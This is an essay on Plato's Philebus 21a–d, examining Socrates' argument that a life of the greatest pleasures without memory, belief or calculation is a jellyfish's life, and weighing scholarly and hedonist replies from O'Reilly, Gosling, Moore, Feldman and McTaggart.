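# Plato's life of pleasure without intelligence (Philebus 21a–d) and its modern counterparts

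## What Socrates asks Protarchus

The *Philebus* is a dialogue by Plato about whether pleasure or intelligence makes a human life happy. Early on, Socrates asks Protarchus, a young defender of pleasure, whether he would choose a whole life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge, belief or the power of calculation. At first Protarchus is certain that he would need nothing but enjoyment. A few lines later he agrees that this would be the life of a sea creature and has no reply.

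Scholars mostly agree that Plato wrote the *Philebus* late in life, though the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests. A computer study of Plato's style grouped it with seven other works, but Rudebusch (2023), in *Plato's Philebus*, notes that something other than date, such as subject matter or a scribe's habits, could explain the likeness. Of the dialogue's three speakers, Socrates leads, as in most of Plato's dialogues. Protarchus, a young man, answers him, while Philebus, an older man whom Protarchus admires, mostly listens. Plato may have invented both Protarchus and Philebus. Readers cite the text by page in Stephanus's 1578 edition, with letters from a to e for the parts of each page. The *Philebus* runs from page 11 to page 67, and the exchange about the life of pleasure takes up most of page 21.

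Plato's *Philebus* opens mid-conversation, with Socrates summing up the two sides (11b–d, in Harold Fowler's 1925 translation). Philebus holds that enjoyment, pleasure and gaiety are good for all living beings. Socrates holds that wisdom, thought, memory, right opinion and true reasoning, which can together be called "intelligence", are better for every being capable of them. Philebus has withdrawn from the argument, so Protarchus takes over his side. Each speaker sets out to show that his candidate is the state of soul that can make life happy for all human beings. They also agree that if some other life turns out better than both, the candidate more akin to it wins.

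Philebus defends an early form of hedonism, the view that pleasure alone is good in itself. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Sommerville (2019), in *Attitudinal Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, states the thesis in a way that leaves open what pleasure is: all and only instances of whatever it takes for someone to be pleased have value in themselves. Plato may have had the astronomer Eudoxus in mind as an opponent. Rudebusch points out that Socrates first describes Philebus as claiming that pleasure is *a* good, whereas Protarchus defends the stronger claim that pleasure and the good are the same. The argument on page 21 is aimed at the stronger claim.

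### The three marks of the good

By 20b the speakers have argued for several pages about whether pleasures differ from one another, and Protarchus wants an answer. Socrates then remembers once hearing, in a dream or perhaps awake, that neither pleasure nor intelligence is the good and that some third thing is better than both. If he can show this, he says, they will not need to sort pleasures into kinds first.

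Vogt argues in *Rethinking the Contest Between Pleasure and Wisdom* that the dialogue's opening pages are about what is good *for* human beings, meaning what makes a human life go well, and that Plato leaves the harder question of what goodness itself is until close to the end. At 20d Socrates and Protarchus agree that the good in this sense must meet three conditions. It must be complete (Fowler's word is "perfect"). It must be sufficient, so that whoever has it needs nothing added. And every intelligent being that knows it must pursue and choose it.

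Rudebusch, drawing on an older commentary, takes completeness to concern the thing's own nature, sufficiency to concern how it meets someone's needs, and choiceworthiness to concern its value to that person. It is hard to test directly whether a life is complete, but easy to describe the life to someone and ask whether he would choose it. Since the good must have all three marks, a refusal rules that life out.

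At 20e, Socrates stipulates that the life of pleasure must contain no intelligence and the life of intelligence no pleasure. He tests them separately because the good must be sufficient, so if either one is the good, it cannot need anything else. Protarchus agrees to be the test subject.

### The life of pleasure, line by line

Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would live his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and Protarchus says that of course he would, and that he would need nothing further. Socrates then asks whether he might need some wisdom, intelligence and power of calculating his wants. Protarchus cannot see why, and replies, "If I have enjoyment, I have everything." In Benjamin Jowett's translation, and in the one the philosopher G. E. Moore quotes, Socrates also asks here whether Protarchus would want sight, following a manuscript reading that many editors correct. Fowler's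 version has only the question about calculation and the like. Socrates has Protarchus confirm that he would be enjoying the greatest pleasures all his life, then begins to list what that life would lack.

Without mind or any intelligence, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he could not remember that he had ever enjoyed himself, and he would retain nothing of one moment's pleasure in the next. Without true opinion, he could not believe that he was enjoying himself even while he was. Without the power of calculation, he could not work out that he would enjoy himself in the future.

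In *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, O'Reilly takes the loss of knowledge as a general statement that the other three losses spell out in stages, each depending on the one before. On this reading, someone with no memory cannot form beliefs about his pleasures, and without them he cannot plan for more. That is possible, but Socrates pairs each loss with its own missing faculty and never says that one causes the next. Rudebusch sets out the four losses as parallel premises, which seems closer to the text.

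The wording about belief matters more. In Fowler's English, Protarchus could not think he was enjoying pleasure "at the time when you were enjoying it". On the plain reading, the enjoyment continues and only the belief is missing. O'Reilly prefers "even if you were enjoying", which does not imply that the enjoyment continues, but admits that the Greek lacks a particle one would expect if that were the meaning. The plain reading also fits what Socrates allowed at the start, a life with the greatest pleasures throughout.

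Socrates then says that such a life would be that of a *pleumōn*, or of one of the animals that live in shells, and not that of a human being. *Pleumōn* is the Greek for "lung", and translators have made it a mollusc (Fowler's choice), an oyster or a sea urchin. It was probably a jellyfish. O'Reilly's evidence is that Aristotle describes the creature as floating unattached, and that his pupil Theophrastus lists its gathering in the sea as a sign of a coming storm. Jellyfish float and gather in this way, but the main rival candidate, a soft coral that usually grows fixed to rock, does not. "Mollusc" is misleading because molluscs include the octopus, which is notably clever, and Socrates wants a creature at the bottom of the scale, one that ancient writers doubted could feel much.

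Protarchus can imagine no other result. When Socrates asks whether they can choose such a life, he replies that the argument has left him "utterly speechless". He does not refuse it until a few lines later, at 21e, after Socrates has also described the opposite life.

With that refusal included, the argument runs as follows.

1. The good is complete, sufficient and chosen by all who know it (20d).
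2. So if pleasure is the good, a life of pleasure needs nothing added to it, and in particular no intelligence (20e).
3. Someone living the life of pleasure would not know or believe that he was enjoying himself, would not remember having done so, and could not calculate that he would do so again (21b–c).
4. That is the life of a jellyfish or a shellfish, not of a human being (21c).
5. Protarchus would not choose it, and neither would anyone else (21e–22b).
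6. So the life of pleasure is neither sufficient nor chosen by all who know it (from 5).
7. Therefore pleasure is not the good (from 1, 2 and 6).

The argument depends most on premise 5. Socrates tells Protarchus what he would lose and Protarchus gives way, but neither of them says which loss decided the matter or why. The argument also moves from one man's answer to everyone's. Rudebusch defends this step as ordinary logic, since one can show that something holds of everybody by showing that it holds of an arbitrarily chosen person. This works only if nothing peculiar to Protarchus drives his answer. He at least started on the side of pleasure, so he was not predisposed to agree with Socrates. But Socrates also protects the premise from dissenters by saying at 22b that anyone who chose differently would be choosing "from ignorance or some unfortunate necessity". A hedonist who happily accepted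 the jellyfish's life would then count as ignorant rather than as a counterexample, which makes a premise about what everyone chooses too easy to defend.

### The life of intelligence and the mixed life

Socrates then tests his own candidate, the life of intelligence (21d–e). He asks whether anyone would want to live with wisdom, mind, knowledge and a perfect memory of everything, but with no pleasure, great or small, and no pain. Protarchus says that neither life looks desirable to him or, he thinks, to anyone else.

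This half of the test is much shorter, and Socrates does not list what this life would lack, though he did so for the life of pleasure. Rudebusch tries to supply the missing reason. He argues that a person who valued only knowledge would want all of it, and would lack some if he had never experienced pleasure. The argument is clever, but nothing in the text prompts it. Protarchus simply seems unattracted to a life without feeling.

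Socrates then asks about a life that joins pleasure and intelligence. Protarchus says everyone will prefer it, "every single person without exception" (22a). The mixed life wins, and pleasure and intelligence both lose their claim to be the good. When Socrates announces that pleasure has failed, Philebus breaks his silence to object that Socrates' mind is not the good either. He does not defend the jellyfish's life. Socrates accepts the objection for his own mind but says the divine mind "is different" (22c).

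Socrates has not proved that pleasure is worthless, since the winning life contains it, or that intelligence is the good, since intelligence failed the same test. He has not even shown that intelligence is good in itself. As Rudebusch observes, a hedonist could accept everything up to 22c and still say that only pleasure makes the mixed life good and that thought is there to serve pleasure.

Socrates sees that the contest for second place is still open. Each side may claim that its candidate causes the mixed life's goodness, or is more like whatever does. Settling this takes most of the remaining dialogue, including a long classification of pleasures that the test of the two lives did not need. In the final ranking (66a–c), Plato puts measure first, then proportion and beauty, then mind and wisdom, then the sciences, arts and true opinions. Pure pleasures, the ones that involve no pain, come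 fifth.

### The most godlike life

A later remark seems to contradict the verdict that everyone would prefer the mixed life. At 33b Socrates is discussing pleasure as restoration, with thirst as a painful drying out and the refilling as a pleasure. A living thing undergoing neither process would feel neither pleasure nor pain. Socrates says that nothing prevents a person who has chosen the life of intelligence from living like that, and that it is perhaps the "most divine of lives". Protarchus adds that gods are not likely to feel joy or its opposite, and Socrates agrees that either would be unseemly for them. But if the most godlike life is the best life, then a life without pleasure is better than the mixed life.

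At 60d–e, well after the remark about the gods, Socrates repeats both halves of the test. The speakers have not changed their minds, and Protarchus complains that it is useless to keep asking the same question.

Sommerville discusses two earlier solutions. Matthew Evans holds that the gods' life really is better but that human beings cannot live it, so the test on page 21 compared only lives that humans can live. Gabriela Carone holds that 33b denies the gods only restorative pleasure, which requires a body that can be depleted. Sommerville agrees with Carone. To explain what pleasures a god could still have, he borrows from Fred Feldman, a contemporary hedonist, the idea that pleasure, for any creature that can think, is the attitude of being pleased *that* something is so. Someone can be pleased that the Trojan War has ended without feeling any bodily sensation, and so could a god. In the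 *Timaeus*, Plato describes the divine craftsman as delighted with the world he has made. Pleasures of this sort are also acts of thinking, so a life full of them would be both pleasant and intelligent, and the godlike life would be a version of the mixed one.

Sommerville's solution is ingenious, but it has a weakness. The Greek verb for what the gods do not do at 33b is *chairein*, "to enjoy oneself", and Vogt shows that the same verb heads the list of pleasures in Philebus's opening thesis, where it covers enjoyment of any kind. The denial at 33b therefore looks general, and Sommerville has to rely on the surrounding talk of restoration to narrow it. Against Evans, he argues that the third mark of the good applies to every being that can know the good, including gods. That is fair, but Socrates had already set the divine mind apart at 22c, and at 22b he spoke of what creatures "able to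 live thus all their lives" would choose, which is close to the restriction Evans needs. Socrates himself says "perhaps" and puts the question off to another time.

None of these answers helps Protarchus. If gods live well without any pleasure, that is another reason to doubt that pleasure is the good, and it does not make the jellyfish's life look any better.

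## What the life of pleasure lacks: three accounts of the case against hedonism

Protarchus never says which of his losses made him concede, so readers have had to infer it. O'Reilly thinks that a creature with no intelligence cannot enjoy anything, so the life of pleasure is not pleasant for whoever lives it. J. C. B. Gosling, in the notes to his 1975 translation of Plato, thinks that the creature does enjoy itself but cannot judge that it does. G. E. Moore, who quotes the passage in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), thinks that Socrates' point would hold even if nobody could have a pleasure without being aware of it. These are three different arguments, and some weaken the case for hedonism more than others.

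### Whether the creature enjoys anything

O'Reilly reads the passage as a reductio, an argument that adopts an opponent's assumption and shows that it leads to absurdity. Here the assumption is that a human life could be the most pleasant one without any thought in it. Socrates accepts this in good faith and then removes thought from the life. Each loss leaves Protarchus less of a self to enjoy anything, until no one is left for whom anything could be pleasant. This version is strong because the life fails by the hedonist's own standard, pleasure, so Protarchus does not have to care about knowledge for its own sake to reject it.

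Much of O'Reilly's evidence is about the jellyfish. O'Reilly thinks Plato chose it because its power to feel was in doubt, while some commentators take it as a mere insult. Greek writers did use the word that way. Epicurus called the philosopher Nausiphanes a jellyfish, and Sextus Empiricus later explained that he meant someone without sensation. Aristotle says that creatures like the jellyfish lack sensation and differ only slightly from plants, but he also says that all animals have touch, and he suspects that sponges, which are fleshy, have some kind of sensation. If Plato had wanted something that obviously feels nothing, he could have chosen a stone, as he does in the *Gorgias*.

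O'Reilly takes the rest of the argument from the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue about the making of the world. Plants in the *Timaeus* have the lowest kind of soul, with pleasant and painful sensations and some desires, but they have no beliefs and cannot reflect on themselves. An animal with a mind notices an effect on part of its body only if the effect is strong enough for particles to pass it along to the mind. A weaker effect stays where it began. Sea creatures rank last among the animals and descend from the most foolish men, whom the gods thought unworthy even of breathing air. O'Reilly concludes from these passages that parts of a jellyfish undergo the kind of restoration that would please another animal, but the jellyfish as a whole never registers it because it has no mind for the effect to reach.

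This shows that Plato could have thought of jellyfish in this way. It is less clear that he says so on page 21, where on the plain reading the enjoyment continues. O'Reilly defends her rendering of 21c by suggesting that the particle missing from the Greek may have dropped out of the text, or that the word for "necessarily" at the start of the sentence means it isn't needed. Either is possible, but the verb is a bigger problem. O'Reilly concedes that the pleasure "does not disappear", and she ends by distinguishing pleasure that the creature undergoes from pleasure that it enjoys. But Socrates' verb throughout these lines is *chairein*, "to enjoy oneself", which would be the wrong word if he meant that the creature has pleasures without enjoying them.

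O'Reilly also links a whole creature's registering a pleasure to its forming a belief about it, but the *Philebus* keeps these apart. At 33d–34a Socrates defines perception as a movement that body and soul share. The soul misses only those changes that die out in the body before reaching it. Gosling points out that perception in this dialogue does not include judgement. So a creature could perceive its own restoration, and enjoy it, without having any beliefs. Apart from the disputed question about sight, Socrates never takes perception away from Protarchus, and O'Reilly herself notes that sensation is missing from his list.

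### Human and animal intelligence

Gosling's reading needs no adjustment to the Greek. He notes that Plato's words for knowing, judging and predicting tend to suggest things that language users do. For Plato, judging is like making a statement to oneself. An animal cannot tell itself "I am enjoying myself", so it cannot recognise that this is true, though it may still be enjoying itself. It does not follow that human beings, who have language, could overlook their own enjoyment. Gosling thinks Socrates is probably contrasting human intelligence with animal intelligence in general, but admits that he cannot tell whether a dog's life would already count as lacking intelligence or whether Socrates would first have to remove the dog's memory.

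That doubt matters because, in the dialogue, dogs have memory. At 35c–d Socrates argues that desire depends on memory in every animal. A thirsty animal's body is in contact only with its lack of drink, so something else must put the animal in touch with the drink it wants, and only memory could do that. In the life of pleasure, nothing of one moment's pleasure would survive into the next, so Protarchus would lose more than the ability to put his memories into words. O'Reilly seems right that the jellyfish falls well below ordinary animals, and Gosling seems right that it still enjoys itself. Most likely, the creature feels each pleasure as it comes, but keeps nothing of it and has no thoughts about it.

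Socrates says that a life of pleasure without intelligence would not be a human one, but Gosling complains that Socrates never develops the point. If Protarchus did come to live this way, his life would be pleasant throughout, and without intelligence he would be unable to miss what he had lost. His refusal beforehand shows that he now wants something besides pleasure, but not that he would be badly off afterwards.

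On Gosling's reading, Protarchus seems committed to preferring a life in which he realises that he is enjoying himself to one in which he just enjoys himself, so being pleasant is not enough to make a life good. However, the losses Socrates asks him to imagine all affect his ability to think about his own enjoyment, and none involves mathematics or any other use of the mind that has nothing to do with his pleasures.

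### Pleasure and the awareness of it

Moore bases an argument on that preference. He says that pleasure is something we can be aware of, so it is distinct from our awareness of it. He then asks whether we would think a pleasure worth aiming at if we never were and never could be aware of it. Moore suspects that people often have pleasures without being aware of them, but his argument does not require this. Even if pleasure and awareness of it always occur together, we can still ask which of them we value.

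He explains this in terms of means and ends. Someone who thinks that pleasure alone is good in itself has to treat awareness of pleasure as a means at most. Perhaps nobody can have pleasure without it, in the way that nobody can have a fire without oxygen, but it adds no value of its own. Pleasure without awareness, if we could get it, would then be just as good. To accept this, we would have to be willing to trade away all our knowledge, including the knowledge that we are happy, in return for being happy. Moore thinks that hardly anyone who sees this clearly will agree to it. His argument comes to this:

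1. If pleasure alone is good in itself, then a pleasure with awareness is no better in itself than the same pleasure without it.
2. A pleasure with awareness is better in itself than the same pleasure without it.
3. So pleasure alone is not good in itself.

According to Moore, hedonists overlooked this because they confused means with ends, a mistake he had already found in John Stuart Mill. They assumed that pleasure always comes with awareness and concluded that it makes no difference which of the two we call good. It would make no practical difference, since anyone who aimed at one would get the other, but it does matter when we ask what is good in itself.

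In Moore's isolation test, we imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask how much value it would have. He thinks this is the only safe way to find out what a thing is worth in itself. Socrates separates the two lives in a similar way at 20e, but he asks whether Protarchus would choose a life, while Moore asks how much value a thing has. The answers can differ. Someone might turn down the jellyfish's life because he is attached to being human and still think that the jellyfish's pleasures are worth something.

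Moore admits that his conclusion does hedonism little damage. Hedonists can reply that by "pleasure" they always meant the awareness of it, and he thinks that for the most part they did. Correcting their formula would matter in practice only if somebody found a way to produce pleasure without awareness. Moore's main aim is to apply the test again, this time to awareness of pleasure. He says that if we imagine this awareness existing alone, it too will seem far less valuable than other things. This second step is the one that threatens hedonism, and the passage from the *Philebus* only prepares for it.

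Even the preparatory step is weaker than it looks, because Moore moves between two kinds of awareness. He starts with pleasures of which nobody is conscious, which sounds like pleasures that nobody feels, but by the end of his quotation from Socrates he is discussing people who never *know* that they are happy. An unfelt pleasure does seem worthless, though perhaps only because it is hard to see why it should count as a pleasure. But a person absorbed in a piece of music may not think about whether she is enjoying it, and her enjoyment seems no less valuable. So premise 2 is convincing for unfelt pleasures but doubtful for felt ones, and if Gosling is right about 21c, the jellyfish's pleasures are felt.

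The disagreement therefore matters a good deal to a hedonist. If O'Reilly is right, a hedonist can reject the jellyfish's life on hedonist grounds, because it contains no enjoyment, but he has to give up the idea that pleasure is possible without thought. If Gosling is right, the life contains all the enjoyment, and a hedonist who rejects it has to explain what else he wanted. Moore's argument depends on our sharing his judgement about what awareness adds, not on what jellyfish can feel.

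### Being wrong about one's own pleasure

Socrates separates enjoying oneself from knowing that one is. *Deceptive Pleasure in Plato's Republic* (van Zoonen 2025) argues that Plato thought people could be wrong about whether they were enjoying themselves at that very moment. Many philosophers would say that Socrates is not entitled to this separation, because anyone who is enjoying himself knows that he is, and anyone who believes that he is enjoying himself is right. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote wrote that a pleasure "is what it seems, neither more nor less".

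The argument comes in book 9 of the *Republic* (583b–585a). Sick people say that nothing is more pleasant than health, and people in great pain say the same about relief. Socrates thinks they are mistaken. Between pleasure and pain is a state of calm, which is neither but seems pleasant next to pain. Glaucon suggests that the calm may actually become pleasant then. Socrates replies that the same calm would have to be painful to someone who has just stopped enjoying himself, so a state that is neither pleasure nor pain would be both. He adds that pleasure and pain are movements in the soul, whereas calm is a kind of rest. People who make this mistake are like someone who has climbed from the basement to the ground floor and, never having seen the floor above, thinks he is at the top of the house.

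Scholars have often tried to avoid attributing this position to Plato by saying that the sick only make bad predictions about how health will feel. Van Zoonen replies that Socrates calls the pleasures themselves fakes, and says in the present tense that the calm appears pleasant and is not. On van Zoonen's account, Plato thinks a pleasure consists of a feeling and a real process of restoration that meets some need of body or soul. Someone who has the feeling without the process is under an illusion, like someone who sees a straight stick in water and thinks it is bent. Socrates argues similarly at *Philebus* 43e–44a that a life that is neither pleasant nor painful cannot turn out to be pleasant, just as something that is neither gold nor silver cannot turn out to be gold.

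The example of the sick man in the *Republic* is of limited help with 21c. He believes that he is enjoying himself when he is not, whereas the creature in the *Philebus* is enjoying itself but has no belief about whether it is, so it is not mistaken. Socrates needs only the claim that someone can enjoy himself without believing that he does. A baby drinking milk seems to be an example.

Van Zoonen's account bears on the dispute between O'Reilly and Gosling. If a pleasure is a restoration that the subject perceives, then a jellyfish that can perceive at all can have pleasures, even if it cannot form beliefs. This is compatible with Gosling's reading but does not settle the dispute, because Van Zoonen takes no position on whether the content of a pleasure has to involve concepts.

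The argument in the *Republic* also depends on its theory of restoration. Van Zoonen acknowledges that Glaucon could have kept his view and treated the pleasure of relief as a counterexample to the theory, which seems the better response. Someone whose toothache has just stopped feels good, and a hedonist who values pleasure for how it feels will see no reason to discount that feeling. Plato can refuse to call it a pleasure, but he has not shown that the person is wrong about how he feels.

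### The greatest pleasures

Socrates offered Protarchus the *greatest* pleasures, and their greatness was a large part of the appeal. Philebus similarly says at 27e that pleasure would not be wholly good if it were not unlimited in quantity and degree. Later in the dialogue, Socrates criticizes these pleasures. Proios, in *A Story of Corruption*, reads this later discussion as explaining how people become hedonists and why they should not trust the experience that persuaded them.

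It starts from an illusion of size (41d–42c). Things look larger or smaller than they are depending on how far away we stand, and Socrates thinks something like this happens when we feel pleasure and pain together. Beside the pain, the pleasure appears larger and more intense than it is. He tells Protarchus to cut off the excess, the part that appears but is not real, and not to call the pleasure taken in it true.

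Many scholars take Socrates' talk of distance to be about time, so that the illusion would concern future pleasures. Proios disagrees, because Socrates describes people perceiving the pleasure and the pain at the same moment. Proios also distinguishes this illusion from one that Socrates discusses earlier, in which a man enjoys picturing himself coming into a great deal of gold. That man's pleasure is false because he starts with a false belief, whereas in the illusion of size the feeling misleads first and the false belief follows.

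Socrates then argues that the greatest pleasures occur in bodies and souls in bad condition (45a–47b), and that pain is mixed in with them, as when someone scratches an itch. When there is much more pleasure than pain in the mixture, the man leaps about, changes colour, shouts, and says that he is dying of delight. He calls these pleasures the greatest and thinks that whoever has most of them is the happiest. Proios takes this to be the hedonist's own reasoning. The man infers what makes a life happy from how great the pleasure feels, but it feels so great partly because of the pain beside it. He can learn to distrust his feelings only from argument, as Protarchus does, because looking harder at them will not correct the error.

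Showing that evidence for hedonism is bad does not show that hedonism is false. A hedonist could also give up the violent pleasures and keep the rest. Gosling objects that violent pleasures are a poor guide to pleasure in general, since most people enjoy their meals without a glutton's excitement. The argument from the illusion of size, like the *Republic*'s account of false pleasures, also assumes that there is more to a pleasure than how it feels. Proios measures the feeling against the bodily change that causes it, but a hedonist can answer that a pleasure is as great as it feels.

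Protarchus gave way at 21d, long before he heard any of this, so it cannot have changed his mind. But it makes the offer he first accepted look much worse. If the greatest pleasures always have pain mixed into them, a whole life of them would also be a life of constant pain. Proios adds that a jellyfish, even if it can perceive, cannot experience its pleasures as having any particular size. So Protarchus, who wanted the life because its pleasures would be the greatest, could not have told while living it that they were.

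## The hedonist's replies

Protarchus gives in quickly, but a more stubborn hedonist could deny that the jellyfish has any pleasure, or say that intelligence matters only for the pleasure it brings. He could also object to Socrates' test, or accept the jellyfish's life and ask what is wrong with it.

### Pleasure has to be felt

Hedonists value pleasure as something felt. If the jellyfish feels nothing, its life contains no pleasure, so rejecting that life is no argument against hedonism. Plato can hardly object, since his own theory of restoration, as Wolfsdorf (2020) reads it in *Plato's Basic Metaphysical Argument against Hedonism*, does not count a bodily change as a pleasure unless it registers in the soul as a pleasant experience.

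This takes care of the argument as O'Reilly reads it, but not as Gosling does, since Gosling's jellyfish feels its pleasures.

A hedonist might do better with a theory on which pleasure itself requires some thought. Fred Feldman has one, and Sommerville borrowed its idea of being pleased *that* something is so in discussing the gods. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, Feldman complains that Moore and many others took pleasure to be one special sensation. He thinks there is no such sensation, since very different feelings can all be pleasures. In *Pleasure and the good life*, Feldman (2004) bases his hedonism on an attitude instead. Shur notes in *What is Good for Spock?* that Feldman compares this attitude to hope and fear, or belief and doubt.

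A creature with no mind may be unable to have such an attitude. Someone who hopes for rain has to be able to think of rain. If being pleased about something works the same way, a creature without beliefs or concepts cannot be pleased about anything, and Socrates' offer of the greatest pleasures without any thought is contradictory. The hedonist can then reject the jellyfish's life because it contains no pleasure. But this view also implies that a newborn baby drinking milk is not enjoying itself, unless we credit it with thoughts about milk.

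Chris Heathwood's version of the attitude theory, which *Unknown pleasures* (Bramble 2019) quotes and criticises, is less demanding. Heathwood holds that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants it, at that time and for its own sake, to be occurring. This may take very little mind. Plato might reply that it still takes memory, since he argues at 35c–d that desire depends on memory, but his argument is about wanting something one lacks, and here the sensation is already present. If a jellyfish can want its sensation in this way, it has pleasures after all. So the hedonist can use the attitude theory to answer Plato only if the attitude is sophisticated, and the more sophisticated it is, the fewer animals and infants can enjoy anything.

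Other philosophers want an account of pleasure to include how it feels. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests that Feldman could say that the attitude itself has a feel. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends the traditional view that enjoyment has its own "feeling tone". On Crisp's view, there is no obvious reason why a creature would need beliefs to enjoy itself.

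Heathwood and Feldman also reject Bramble's claim that people can have a pleasure while being entirely unaware of it. Bramble cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost his sense of smell and found his whole world poorer, though he had perhaps never consciously noticed most of the smells he missed. Heathwood replies that the man must have been weakly aware of them, or he could not have noticed when they stopped. Heathwood thinks the man lacked only a confident belief, at the time, that he was having these sensations. Bramble doubts that people could be even weakly aware of all the hundreds of small pleasures he thinks they have at any moment.

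Heathwood's distinction applies at 21c, where Socrates takes away Protarchus's belief that he is enjoying himself but doesn't say that Protarchus also loses the weaker awareness. If Protarchus keeps it, he feels his pleasures, and a hedonist should count them.

Feldman doubts that the patient's unnoticed smells were pleasures at all. He imagines someone whose life is full of unconscious pleasant smells and who has no other pleasures or pains. This person would not be impressed if a hedonist told him that he had enjoyed a very good life. Bramble answers that the smells may have done him a little good, and that his life is poor because he missed every other kind of pleasure. This reply seems right for a life of faint smells, but it is harder to apply to Protarchus, who was to have the greatest pleasures, unless some of those pleasures require thought.

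### Intelligence as a means to more pleasure

Some of the mental abilities missing from Plato's life of pleasure probably increase pleasure. People enjoy remembering a good holiday and looking forward to the next one, and they use calculation to arrange it. A hedonist can therefore say that Protarchus was right to want intelligence, because he would get more pleasure with it.

The text supports this reply surprisingly well. Gosling points out in his commentary that Socrates can be read as admitting intelligence to the mixed life on "straight hedonistic grounds". Remembering and recognising one's enjoyments could add to them, and predicting them helps one to get more. But Protarchus refuses a life of perfect knowledge because it has no pleasure in it, and nobody suggests that he wants the pleasure in order to think better. If anything, the two refusals together make pleasure look like the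 end and intelligence like the means. Plato later treats branches of knowledge as deserving a place in the good life and uses them to decide which pleasures to admit, but Gosling thinks that nothing Protarchus conceded on page 21 justifies this.

Socrates offered Protarchus the *greatest* pleasures, so the pleasure that memory and anticipation add cannot explain why Protarchus isn't indifferent to having intelligence as well. Suppose that eating, drinking and similar enjoyments, without any thought, give him 60 units of pleasure a day, and that memory and anticipation add 20 each. A hedonist choosing between 60 and 100 should want intelligence. But if 100 is the most pleasure a person can have in a day, then Socrates is offering Protarchus 100 without intelligence, and adding intelligence cannot take him any higher. If it would take him to 120, then 100 was not the most he could have, and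 Socrates has not yet given him what he promised. Once he has the greatest pleasures, a hedonist should be indifferent between the two lives.

The hedonist's best reply is that a life without intelligence cannot contain the greatest pleasures, as Socrates promises. As Gosling says in his introduction, such a life excludes many pleasures, including those of memory, and leaves a person unable to work out better combinations of the rest. In the example, a life without thought can never get above 60. "The greatest pleasures" would then have to mean the greatest that a thoughtless creature could have, and Protarchus could refuse them without giving up hedonism. Gosling adds that realising one is enjoying oneself might be a further pleasure, or might make the first one greater.

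This is a good answer to Socrates, but a critic can ask the question again with the amounts of pleasure made equal. The critic counts all the pleasures of memory and self-awareness in the life with thought, then imagines a thoughtless life that somehow contains just as much pleasure. Perhaps no such life is possible, but Moore's isolation test also requires us to imagine things that could never exist alone, and we can still ask what they would be worth. Most people would want the life with thought in it, and I suspect most hedonists would too.

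The hedonist can still distrust that preference. Memory and planning have been useful to us all our lives, and we may go on wanting them even after someone stipulates that they bring no extra pleasure. We may also imagine the case wrongly. Sprigge (2000) suggests that when Moore thought he was conceiving of a beautiful world without any consciousness, he was really conceiving of how it would appear to someone enjoying its beauty. Protarchus might make a similar mistake by picturing himself inside the jellyfish, bored and aware of what he had lost. These suspicions give the hedonist a reason not to concede, since they explain how someone might misjudge the case, but they don't show that anyone does.

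### Eudoxus, Plato and Aristotle on adding goods

A different complaint is that Socrates' test is unfair because nothing could pass it. This complaint goes back to Aristotle's discussion of Eudoxus' hedonism in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1172b9–35). According to Aristotle, people believed Eudoxus more for his character than for his arguments, because he was remarkably self-controlled and nobody thought he praised pleasure just because he was fond of it.

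Eudoxus argued that all creatures, rational or not, aim at pleasure, and that each finds its own good as it finds its own food. He also argued that all creatures avoid pain for its own sake, so they must choose its opposite for its own sake, and that nobody asks what the point of feeling good is. He added that pleasure makes any good, such as a just or temperate action, more worth choosing, and that only the good itself can increase the good.

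Aristotle replies that this last argument shows only that pleasure is one good among others, since any good is more worth choosing together with another good than alone. He then says that Plato used the same kind of argument to prove the opposite:

1. Nothing added to the good can make it more desirable.
2. The pleasant life is more desirable with wisdom than without it.
3. So pleasure is not the good.

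Aristotle sees that this argument applies to more than pleasure. If adding anything good in itself makes a thing more desirable, then that thing is not the good. Wisdom is therefore not the good, because wisdom with pleasure is better than wisdom alone, and neither is justice if a just life is better with friends in it. Aristotle asks what could pass this test and still be something human beings can have, and says that this is what he is looking for.

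The conclusion that no single ingredient of a life is the good isn't absurd. Socrates accepts it about his own candidate, intelligence, and people who believe in many goods never claimed otherwise. The test is a problem for hedonists because they claim that only pleasure is good in itself.

But hedonists have a better objection, which uses Eudoxus' own principle. Wisdom might improve a pleasant life by making it more pleasant, in which case only pleasure has increased the good. To rule this out, Plato has to show that wisdom improves the life even when the amount of pleasure stays the same. This is the comparison of 100 with 100 again, and the principle about adding goods doesn't settle it.

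The hedonist can also ask whether the test applies to ingredients of a life or only to whole lives. Wolfsdorf guesses that something can be complete in itself and still insufficient, because it is by nature part of a larger whole, and he infers that the good, for Plato, is something like wholeness. On this reading, a whole life might pass the test, but an ingredient of a life never could. A hedonist may only have meant that pleasure is the ingredient that makes the whole life good. Even the mixed life has not clearly passed. Gosling notes that Socrates has shown at most that it is better than the other two lives, so Plato could still add ingredients to it.

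### Accepting the oyster's life

A committed hedonist can say that Protarchus should have accepted the life of pleasure without intelligence. Socrates would call such a hedonist ignorant, but Gosling thinks this response makes the argument circular.

J. M. E. McTaggart, a British idealist philosopher, defended something close to the bold reply in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compares a human life of a million years, full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He holds that the oyster-like life is better if it lasts long enough, and eventually becomes a million times better. Kraut (2017), who sets out McTaggart's claim in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, shortens the human life to about eighty-five or ninety years and gives the oyster mild pleasure and no pain.

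The reasoning is simple addition. Suppose a wonderful human life is worth 1,000 units a year and lasts 90 years, for a total of 90,000 units. An oyster whose life is worth 1 unit a year reaches the same total after 90,000 years, and after 90 billion years its life is worth a million times as much. If the human life were better, the oyster would take longer to overtake it, but would still do so if it lived long enough.

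McTaggart's oyster has some consciousness and only mild pleasure, so its life exceeds the human life in value by lasting longer, whereas Plato's Protarchus was to have the greatest pleasures for an ordinary lifetime. If those pleasures are worth 2,000 units a year, his life comes to 180,000 units in 90 years, which is more than the human life without any extra time. If O'Reilly is right that he would enjoy nothing, the total is zero however long he lives. McTaggart would not object to the creature's ignorance of its own good, because he holds in *The Individualism of Value* (1908) that only conscious beings and their states have value, but that they can have it without knowing that they do.

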